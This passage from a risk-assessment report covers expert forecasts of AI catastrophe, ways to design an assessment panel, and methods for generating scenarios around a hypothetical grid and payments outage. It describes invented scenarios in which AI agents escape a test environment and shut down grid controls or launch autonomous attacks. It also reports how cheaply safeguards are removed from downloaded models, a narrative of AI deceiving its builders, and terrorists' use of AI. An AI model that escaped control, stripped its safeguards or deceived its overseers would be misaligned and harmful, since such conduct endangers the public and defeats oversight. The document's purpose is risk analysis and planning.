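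In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the risk by 2100, from any cause, at 20 per cent for a global catastrophe and 6 per cent for human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The groups disagreed most about AI. The specialists' median for extinction caused by AI was about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

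Four months of discussion hardly changed this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

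Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical reasons. One recalled that he waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast, and that most people's notes looked hasty. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complex questions and had wanted calls.

The institute's next project, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, included calls between participants. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" specialists for an eight-week adversarial collaboration in the spring of 2023, in which people who disagree investigate the disagreement together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

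The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussion only partly explains these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

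The two groups also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would on average shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

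The project was more successful at identifying what the disagreement was about, and much of it concerned timing. The median date by which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. The groups' median probabilities for a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. One sceptic thought that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

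*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the views of academics who have tried adversarial collaboration on their own research questions. About 34 per cent said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several in the last group thought the collaboration had shown where each theory holds.

An expert who puts the chance of the outage at one in 20 and one who puts it at one in 5,000 are therefore unlikely to agree on a figure after two days of talks. The organisers of the assessment can still expect to learn which evidence each would accept and whether both would fund the same generators.

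### How the short-run forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of them. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
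|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Scores on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Scores on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, which is a reason to give them more weight on what AI systems will soon be able to do. This evidence is not overwhelming, because all four results reflect the same surprise about language models, and anyone who simply expected fast progress would have done well on every one.

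Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than assuming that recent trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their view of the long-run dangers, so the specialists' better record on AI benchmarks is little help in deciding who is right about extinction.

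### A survey of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, participants answer a questionnaire separately instead of meeting. They then read the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of this process between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

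The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. On most questions, each expert rated only the kinds they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each kind. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, began at a million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to institutions on a similar scale.

If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the category nearest to the outage, the average was 21 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical and cost-effective precautions. The survey did not specify those precautions, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

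These figures are much higher than the tournament's equivalent forecasts for 2030, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Much of the gap must come from definitions, since the tournament's catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. Some of it may come from who answered the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The team could track invitations to 826 people, 20 per cent of whom completed the survey.

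The averages also hide considerable disagreement. The published interval around the 21 per cent, from about 15 to 27.5, shows how precisely the sample estimates the average, and individual experts were much further apart. Saeri and colleagues report that, on severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. In the outage example, the average of one in 20 and one in 5,000 is about one in 40, which neither expert believes, and it would hardly change if the second expert switched to one in five million. Combining forecasts does improve accuracy on questions whose answers are later known, as it did with the median forecasts in the tournament. A minister should see both the average and the individual estimates.

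Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only their own subjects, which was sensible because knowledge of one step in a scenario does not make someone a good judge of the next. When they asked everyone to name three top concerns from the whole list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, although severity ratings from experts on that subject had placed it 20th. The gap may reflect publicity, or worries that the severity scale did not capture.

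The precaution did not extend to the sectors where the harm would occur. Participants needed two years in a role such as AI research, safety or policy, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. An engineer with 30 years in a grid control room and no AI work would have failed the screening. The panel still rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are, and placed finance among the most exposed. These ratings are useful as the opinion of AI experts, but a bank could not learn from them how long it would take to recover. The severity scale also had no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so it would not have suited the outage, with its hypothetical loss of €20 billion.

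### Facts that only one person knows

Even a panel with the right people may not use what they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to each rival's four. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose A.

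In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. The four members together still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A. In groups where most members initially favoured candidate B, discussion raised support for B from 61 to 75 per cent. Psychologists call this way of distributing facts a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining what each of them knows.

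Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of remembering and mentioning it. If all four members know it, the chance that the group hears it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if only one knows it. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

The outage could easily contain a hidden profile. Suppose the payments manager knows that the backup data centre depends on one substation, and the grid engineer knows that this substation comes last in the restart plan. Neither fact is alarming on its own, but together they mean that card payments will stay down for days after most homes have power again. Everyone on the panel has read the same news stories about escaped AI agents, so the discussion will drift towards those.

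One helpful procedure is to have members write down their estimates and the relevant facts privately before they meet. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, an article that draws on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

The chair can then keep the estimates private until the group has discussed the reasons. In nearly all of Stasser and Titus's groups, the winning candidate had at least as much support as any other before anyone spoke, so starting with the numbers may settle the matter too early. The wording of the question can also help. Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* used student discussions of a murder mystery to test the idea that groups overlook less when they believe the problem has a correct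 answer. "How many hours can the data centre run on its own fuel?" is better in this respect than "How worried should we be about payments?"

Dissent needs some protection. In 25 of the 1985 groups, three members initially favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. The seven groups that chose A even though the facts were divided among their members all had at least two members who favoured him from the start. Splitting the group between the two weaker candidates did not help. A chair can therefore ask two people to argue a minority view together, and include their names and reasons in the written result. Naming dissenters during a Delphi round would remove the anonymity that protects junior people from senior ones, so their names should be added only at the end and with their agreement.

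It also helps to have different people write and judge a scenario, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. Someone who has spent a week making a story convincing is badly placed to notice its weakest link. The evidence for all these procedures comes largely from students working on invented problems, and senior engineers may behave differently. But the procedures take a few hours, and a panel that misses the substation could leave the country unprepared for several more days without payments.

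### Insiders and their interests

Employees of AI companies have the best access to the evidence. They may know how agents behaved in unpublished tests, which safeguards failed, and how long it took anyone to notice. They also have a stake in the answer. An employee who owns shares may prefer to hear that the danger is manageable, and one who wants to impress customers or investors may exaggerate what the product can do.

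Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty in forecasting. They think AI companies are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, but expect some to hesitate to share the results because of competitors and possible regulation. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

If the panel excluded company staff altogether, it would lose much of its evidence on the first step. It is better to treat them as witnesses who answer questions and hand over test records, while people without a stake decide what the records show. This works only if the company hands over the records, which a government may need legal powers to require.

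Other members have interests too. A grid operator may understate its weaknesses to avoid blame, or overstate them to get a subsidy. Security firms sell protection, and some safety researchers depend on donors who worry about AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study, which placed finance among the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues say the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data or analysis, and there is no sign that it did. A panel should likewise declare its members' interests so that readers can consider them, and should have at least two people with different employers for every step.

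### The complaint about a narrow community

Critics of AI safety say that much of the field's work comes from a small circle of people who share friends, funders and assumptions. Many people in this circle have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI risk. The critics argue that if the circle also chooses the experts for a survey, the results will largely reflect its own opinion.

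The studies above give the complaint some support. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted figures from its full paper showing that about 42 per cent of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. They also noted that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the specialists who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the adversarial collaboration, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended its concerned participants. Sarma and colleagues make the milder criticism that forecasting relies on too few disciplines, and suggest adding econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

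One reply is that people who take a danger seriously before others do will naturally be over-represented among those who have studied it. Early climate scientists were also a small group. The source of an argument also does not settle whether it is right. The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress suggest that they had relevant knowledge, and Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics were not a cross-section of society either, since nine of the 11 were superforecasters.

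The Delphi study recruited more widely, using nominations, professional networks and an open form as well as a database of experts, and its estimates were still high. This weakens the idea that a single movement is responsible for all the concern. Self-selection remains a problem, however, and 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America.

The replies give fairly strong reasons to listen to the community, but only weak reasons to draw the whole panel from it. Members of a narrow panel will tend to share blind spots as well as opinions, and more discussion cannot reveal a fact that none of them knows. For the outage, the easiest remedy is to recruit people whose careers have nothing to do with AI. A restart engineer has no particular reason to believe or disbelieve in dangerous agents, and can say what a week without power would involve in either case.

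### A panel for the outage

The following panel is invented. Each field supplies one person to help write the scenario and another, from a different employer, to judge it.

| Field | Writer | Judge | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | University researcher who studies agents | Tester from a public AI institute | Whether a model or agent could do what the scenario requires |
| Security | Specialist who attacks networks with permission | Head of defence at a telephone company | Whether the attack would get through, and who would notice |
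| Electricity | Control-room engineer from the national grid | Retired restart engineer from a neighbouring country | How far the blackout spreads and how long the restart takes |
| Payments | Operations manager at a card network | Central bank official | What works offline, and how banks correct their records |
| People and institutions | Sociologist who studies disasters | Economist who studies regulation | What households, companies and ministries would do |

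A generalist forecaster joins the judges to ask the questions specialists no longer ask. An employee of an AI company attends as a witness, and a chair from outside all these fields runs the meeting. The panel works within bounds the minister has already set.

1. **Two weeks before the meeting.** Each member privately estimates the steps in their own field and writes down three relevant facts that they think nobody else on the panel knows. The chair circulates the facts and keeps the estimates closed.
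2. **First morning.** The panel goes through the outage in order, from the model to the last corrected bank account. The person who knows a step best speaks first, and nobody gives a probability.
3. **First afternoon.** The company witness answers questions about past tests and incidents, hands over the records and leaves. The writers then draft the scenario.
4. **Second morning.** Two members argue that the attack would fail early, and two others argue that the outage would outlast the week. The chair chooses at least one person in each pair who already leans that way, since people who are only playing a part may give up too easily.
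5. **Second afternoon.** The judges meet without the writers and mark every step as supported, disputed or unsupported, giving the reason before the mark. The chair then opens the estimates, and all the members revise their own in private.
6. **One week later.** The minister receives the scenario with a list of the remaining disagreements and the people on each side.

For each entry on the list, the chair records whether the members disagree about a fact, about how something works, or about what matters. Sarma and colleagues also recommend this distinction. If the card network's manager believes the backup data centre has three days of fuel and the central bank official believes it has one, somebody can measure the tank. If the engineers disagree about whether a partial restart would make the grid unstable, they can run a simulation, though they may still argue about its assumptions. The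 minister settles disagreements about what matters.

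## Generating scenarios that cover the possibilities

A panel that lists AI disasters from scratch will mostly list the ones its members have already heard about. According to Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026), the commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination". Officials did imagine more events afterwards, but mostly of the kind that had just happened. Of the 15 American planning scenarios, which date from the years after the attacks, 12 concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, a hurricane and an earthquake.

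Many of the familiar stories about AI come from fiction. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) points out that novels and films have to entertain, and that they tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to picture than an algorithm. Popular stories then crowd out less dramatic ones. Kilian (2024) begins a paper on AI risk with a US Air Force colonel who told a conference in 2023 about a simulated drone that attacked its operator for getting in its way. The colonel later said that he had misspoken and that nobody had run such a simulation, but by then the story had spread worldwide.

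Group discussion can reduce the number of scenarios people think of, because only one person can speak at a time and the others forget or drop ideas while they wait. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that people who listed ideas separately and then pooled them produced more ideas than the same number of people talking together.

The usual way to cover a wider range of scenarios is to give people a starting point they would not have chosen. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and advises companies to combine several.

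### Forward from a change in AI

In forward reasoning, analysts start with a new AI capability, or a new way for people to access AI systems, and ask what would follow. They pick a few driving forces, such as the price of running a model or the rules on releasing one, combine them in consistent ways and write a short narrative for each combination. Then they look for the harm each narrative could lead to.

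For the outage, the change could be that anyone can download a model as good at hacking as the best closed models of mid-2026. Stephen Casper said in his Harvard Gazette interview that this might happen by around Christmas, because downloadable models have fairly reliably trailed closed ones by about six months. The analysts would ask who uses the model in the first week. Both criminals and the banks' own security teams would, and the scenario branches on which group finds the security flaws first. It branches again on whether a small electricity supplier can install patches as fast as a large bank can.

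This method makes good use of what people already know about trends, and it can reveal harms that nobody had listed. Koessler and Schuett warn that it gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. There is also little evidence that the scenarios it produces come true. A common failure in AI work is to follow the technology closely for several steps and then jump to an outcome such as a power grid failure, without asking how it would happen.

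### Backward from a harm

Backward reasoning avoids that jump by starting from the harm. In the fishbone method, named after the shape of its diagram, analysts write the harm at the head and draw a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, procedures and management. They ask "how might that occur?" under each bone and repeat the question until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett cite an aviation example in which a plane's tyre fails because the tyres are mismatched, and they are mismatched because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

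Suppose the harm is four days without card payments. Under "equipment", a data centre has lost power. Under "procedures", the banks may have disconnected from the card network as a precaution and have no agreed test for when to reconnect. Under "people", staff may be unable to log in because their security codes arrive by mobile phone and the phone masts' batteries are flat. The last two causes would prolong the disruption from almost any attack, and someone who started from the latest model would probably not have thought of them.

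A fishbone diagram depends on its categories, since analysts will miss any cause that doesn't fit one of them. It also handles feedback poorly, such as bank customers withdrawing cash because other customers are doing so. On subjects that experts have discussed for years, asking "why?" again may only organize what they already know.

The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is a quicker version for groups. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. They each spend a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading out one reason at a time until none are left. Writing first avoids the problem of waiting to speak, and the exercise lets a junior member criticise the plan without seeming disloyal.

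Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The claim rests on an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which varied whether an event lay in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Placing the event in the past made little difference. Telling people it was certain led them to give longer explanations, with more specific incidents. But the experiment measured how much people wrote and what kind of reasons they gave, and did not test whether the reasons were right.

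Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later asked students to evaluate a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as by listing pros and cons. That is useful if planners are overconfident, but it does not show that the students found the plan's real weaknesses. The evidence supports telling a panel as a fact that the power has been off for a week, but gives less reason to add a fictional date or a mock news bulletin.

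### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

The October 2026 pre-mortem that Casper helped write for Harvard's Belfer Center assumes that AI has enabled a major terrorist attack. He told the Harvard Gazette that the aim was to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, to have a better-informed debate ready so that it does not happen again.

The group's main finding is that the model would probably be either a closed model with poor safeguards or one that anyone can download. Developers of closed models can train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and ban suspicious users, and Casper thinks these defences are strong when a company uses all of them. Hardly any of them work once somebody has the model on their own computer. He estimated that retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs at most a few thousand dollars. He also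 said that a search of one website finds about 15,000 models already altered to stop them refusing.

This makes at least the first step of the criminal version of the outage more credible. It cannot show that terrorism deserves more attention than accidents, because the group assumed terrorism from the start. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and notes that speculative worst cases have shaped many of the claims about it.

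Familiar scenarios can also dominate assessments of terrorism. Casper said that companies and public institutes mainly test for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance, and some evidence supports it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria, who described using commercial AI systems to study failed attacks, improve their bombs and work out new tactics. None of these cases reached the scale of a catastrophe, but several small improvements can add up to a new ability, and former members said that AI had helped them learn to arm drones.

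### Every combination of declared axes

In morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, a group lists the features in which scenarios can differ and the possible values of each. It must then consider every combination, including those it would not otherwise have thought of. A set of scenarios chosen by a stated rule like this is called a scenario library.

Mengesha and colleagues give each feature, or axis, two values. For AI combined with cyber operations they use these:

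- **Intent**: whether somebody deliberately aims at the outcome.
- **Concentration**: whether few people have access to the capability or many do.
- **Autonomy**: whether the AI system takes the decisive action itself or a person has to approve it.

Three axes with two values each give eight cells. The scenarios below are invented, and all end in the week-long outage.

| Intent | Access | Decisive action | Scenario |
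|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Concentrated | Autonomous | A hostile state names the grid as a target and leaves its own unreleased agents to choose the steps |
| Intended | Concentrated | A person approves | An employee of an AI company lends a restricted model to a foreign intelligence service, whose officers approve each step |
| Intended | Diffuse | Autonomous | Extremists start agents on a downloaded model, tell them to cause a blackout and walk away |
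| **Intended** | **Diffuse** | **A person approves** | **Criminals direct a downloaded model through a long intrusion and give the final order** |
| **Unintended** | **Concentrated** | **Autonomous** | **Agents leave an AI company's test environment and shut down grid controls while pursuing their task** |
| Unintended | Concentrated | A person approves | An engineer approves a faulty repair that a restricted security model proposed, and installs it at every substation |
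| Unintended | Diffuse | Autonomous | Many firms run defensive agents built on one free model, and a false alarm makes them all disconnect at once |
| Unintended | Diffuse | A person approves | Programmers at several suppliers accept the same faulty code from a free model, and it fails everywhere on the same date |

The two versions of the running example, in bold, differ on all three axes, so they are a good pair if the minister can consider only two scenarios. One of them also has precedents. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. But six cells remain, and the last three in the table have no attacker, so a group listing cyberattacks would probably have missed them. Catching criminals would not prevent these scenarios, but a rule against installing the same change at every substation on one day might.

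Filling in the cells also shows where a definition is unclear. In 2021, criminals seeking a ransom broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The criminals intended the intrusion but apparently not the fuel shortage that followed. Mengesha and colleagues' definition is based on whether the outcome was intended, so the event counts as unintended, although most people would call it an attack.

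The method's main weakness is that it varies only the factors somebody has explicitly listed. The eight cells don't differ in how well the defenders use AI, or in whether the attack comes during a war. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would define a different space, and argue that a declared bias is better than a hidden one. Adding axes quickly adds a lot of work, since six two-valued axes would give 64 cells. Software testers reduce the number by choosing cells so that every pair of values appears together at least once. Six cells are then enough for six axes, though a disaster that needs three particular conditions at once could still be missed.

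### Why the library has fewer than 32 scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues apply this method to four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber operations. For each class, they choose three axes from a list of six. The axes for loss of control include whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves and whether the harm is tangible. When several scenarios fit the same cell, they use the most severe one.

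Four classes of eight cells should give 32 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues instead report 28 in their discussion of the paper's limits and 29 in a figure comparing the library with government scenarios, and they do not explain either number. They report two results as shares of the library, 0.04 and 0.32. These match 1 and 9 scenarios out of 28, but no whole number of scenarios out of 29 or 32 rounds to either share. So they probably used 28 scenarios for the ratings, and the 29 may be a mistake or a later addition.

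The empty cells matter more than the arithmetic. A cell may be empty because the combination makes no sense, such as an illegitimate seizure of power that nobody intended. But Mengesha and colleagues took every scenario from published sources, so a cell could also be empty because nobody had written about that combination. An assessor would want to know which, because the method should find plausible combinations that no one has described. A library should list its empty cells with a reason for each.

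### Prompting from a list of known risks

Analysts can also work through a taxonomy, a published classification of risks, and ask how each entry could contribute to the harm. According to Koessler and Schuett, organisations build a taxonomy by collecting the risks they already know about, sorting them into categories that do not overlap, and looking for gaps.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024, is the best-known example for AI. It collects risks from dozens of earlier classifications and sorts them into seven domains, including misinformation, malicious use and the failures of AI systems themselves. It also records whether a person or an AI system caused each risk, whether it was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. In the first edition, only about a tenth of the risks arose before release. These include agents escaping from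 a test, so an analyst who sampled scenarios in proportion to the number of risks in each category might easily have missed them.

For the outage, assessors could use the misinformation domain to add a false report that a bank has failed, which could turn a payments fault into a rush to withdraw cash. They could use the domain on people's dealings with AI to add control-room staff who have come to rely on an assistant that needs the internet. Both additions are useful and take only minutes to find. But working through a list encourages people to write one sentence per heading, each with one cause. The worst outcomes, however, often combine causes from two headings. A taxonomy built from published work also has the same gaps as that work.

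### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can fill eight cells in a minute, and could fill 64 with little more effort. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4 to write stories about harms from AI with and without a new transparency law, and asked people to rate how severe and plausible the harms were. The study shows that models can write scenarios that people can judge, but it doesn't establish that models identify dangers a good panel would miss.

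Language models may not add much variety to a set of scenarios. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories better on average, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without help. Such similarity would be a serious fault in a scenario library. A model has also learned from the same films and news reports as everyone else, so the prompt "write me ten AI catastrophes" is likely to produce much the same list as people would write unaided. It seems better to give the model one cell of the scenario grid, the assessment's bounds and an unusual starting condition, and to do this many times in separate conversations.

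Generated scenarios also need to be judged. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) includes a scoring guide for judges, which appear to be language models. They rate each scenario from 1 to 5 for severity, for the number of people affected and for plausibility in the United States in 2029. A scenario that needs technology that does not exist scores 1 for plausibility, and one with a weak mechanism scores 2. Under the guide, judges must not explain their scores, which saves time but leaves a panel unable to see why a scenario scored 2. Mengesha and colleagues, who tried using language models to rate government capabilities, say that anyone relying on such ratings must first check the models against experts. Fluent writing can hide a missing step, so a grid engineer should still read any scenario about the grid.

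### One detailed story or several worlds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known single narrative about advanced AI. It describes in detail how AI systems take over the work of improving AI and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, in 2027. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had written a similar story in 2021. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on a co-writer's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader who missed the date on the 2021 story could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years.

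The story is specific enough to check, and in February 2026 Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. Grouping the predictions by category, they found that events had moved at between 58 and 66 per cent of the story's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, which they considered a worse guide. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

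They graded their own work, though not leniently. One of them later commented on the AI Futures Project blog that the grade might be too harsh, because the story had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, and that overestimate lowered the measured progress since then. More importantly, the grades cover only the opening of the story, so they are decent evidence about the speed of AI progress but almost no evidence about whether AI systems would later deceive the people who built them.

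Supporters of such narratives argue that critics have to say which step they reject. Sarma and colleagues report the sceptics' reply that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If a story has 12 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 28 per cent chance. Readers rarely notice this, because detail makes a story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the Soviet Union and the United States were to break off relations for any reason, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though the first question already covered its scenario. The outage panel's use of separate judges is a safeguard against this effect.

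The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes the opposite approach and describes five worlds without giving any of them a probability:

- **Slow Burn**: progress slows, few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms.
- **Open Frontier**: progress slows, but AI spreads widely and security measures struggle.
- **Augmented Growth**: AI matches most people at most mental work, people stay involved, and international standards keep systems mostly secure.
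- **Transformation Economy**: AI is about as capable, but it displaces many workers and most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off**: AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

The office builds its scenarios morphologically, by combining points on several axes. In 2023, it developed the first set from five axes with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The resulting *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) include "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". The update uses six axes with five points each, which would give 15,625 combinations, so the office has to choose mostly by judgement. Voting is a sensible way to reduce the scenarios to a number that people can remember, but it also allows experts to favour familiar stories.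 The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers four trajectories for similar purposes.

Worlds of this kind are too broad to serve as worst cases because they don't include specific decisions, such as whether to disconnect the banks in the first hour of the outage. They are more useful as settings for particular scenarios. The criminal version of the outage seems to fit best in Open Frontier, and the straying agents in Take-Off. Mengesha and colleagues checked every scenario in their library against the five worlds and judged that each could happen in at least two. They also found that the library as a whole fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn, which suggests that their sources were mostly about rapid progress.

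### Catastrophes without a first day

Nearly every scenario so far begins with an event, such as an escape or an intrusion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe without one. They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after them. Each replacement may look sensible, since a company that refuses to adopt AI will fall behind its rivals. People could permanently lose their influence, and perhaps the means to live, even if no AI system seizes power.

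In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses "decay" for breakdowns without a single war or takeover. His first impression is that they are highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because he sees no obvious way for them to lead to a permanent catastrophe. The main exception is the spread of dangerous weapons. Much of his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues seems to be about whether people would notice the decline and still have enough power to reverse it.

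An event-based library will almost automatically leave out such cases. Mengesha and colleagues preferred classes with clear triggers where possible, because these make it easier to see when a crisis starts and where a government could step in. That is reasonable for emergency planning, but one scenario in their library, "Winning the AGI Race", fitted badly. None of the 13 government capabilities they rated was indispensable to it, and they acknowledged that it might not be an emergency-response problem at all.

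Writers can handle a slow scenario by describing it year by year. Suppose that in the first year a grid operator lets an AI system balance supply and demand while engineers watch. In the third year the operator stops replacing engineers who retire, and by the fifth only two people on staff have ever restarted the grid by hand. None of these changes is dramatic enough to make the news. Then an ordinary storm causes a blackout that lasts three weeks, because so few people know how to restart the grid.

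### When to stop adding scenarios

Somebody can always invent another variant, so the panel needs a rule for when to stop. A reasonable rule is to keep a new scenario only if it contains a causal step that no earlier one had or requires an action that no earlier one did. Moving the attack from January to February usually does neither. In a hypothetical tally for the outage, the first eight scenarios call for 31 different actions and the next four add six. If five more, written by people who had not seen the library, add no new causal steps or actions, the panel can stop.

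When a panel estimates how much a list of scenarios leaves out, a high estimate is worth taking seriously, but a low one is weak evidence that the list is complete. Martin reports that researchers in a 2019 survey of AI catastrophes gave a median of 20 per cent to "other" after considering five named scenarios, and he used their descriptions of "other" to build new categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and those who saw the full version put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three branches, that figure should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent.

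Two teams working separately give a better check. If they list *a* and *b* causes, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total number of causes is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Biologists use the same formula to count fish, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed. Suppose one team lists 12 ways for the outage to last a week and the other lists 10. If eight are the same, the estimated total is 15, and the teams have already found 14 of them. If only three are the same, the estimated total is 40, and the teams have found 19. The formula assumes that every way is equally easy to think of. In practice both teams will think of the famous ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

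## Tracing the causal steps and testing them against evidence

Analysts break a scenario from the library into separate, checkable claims to find out which of its steps are supported by evidence. Touzet and colleagues list what a complete scenario should contain: the initial danger, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm.

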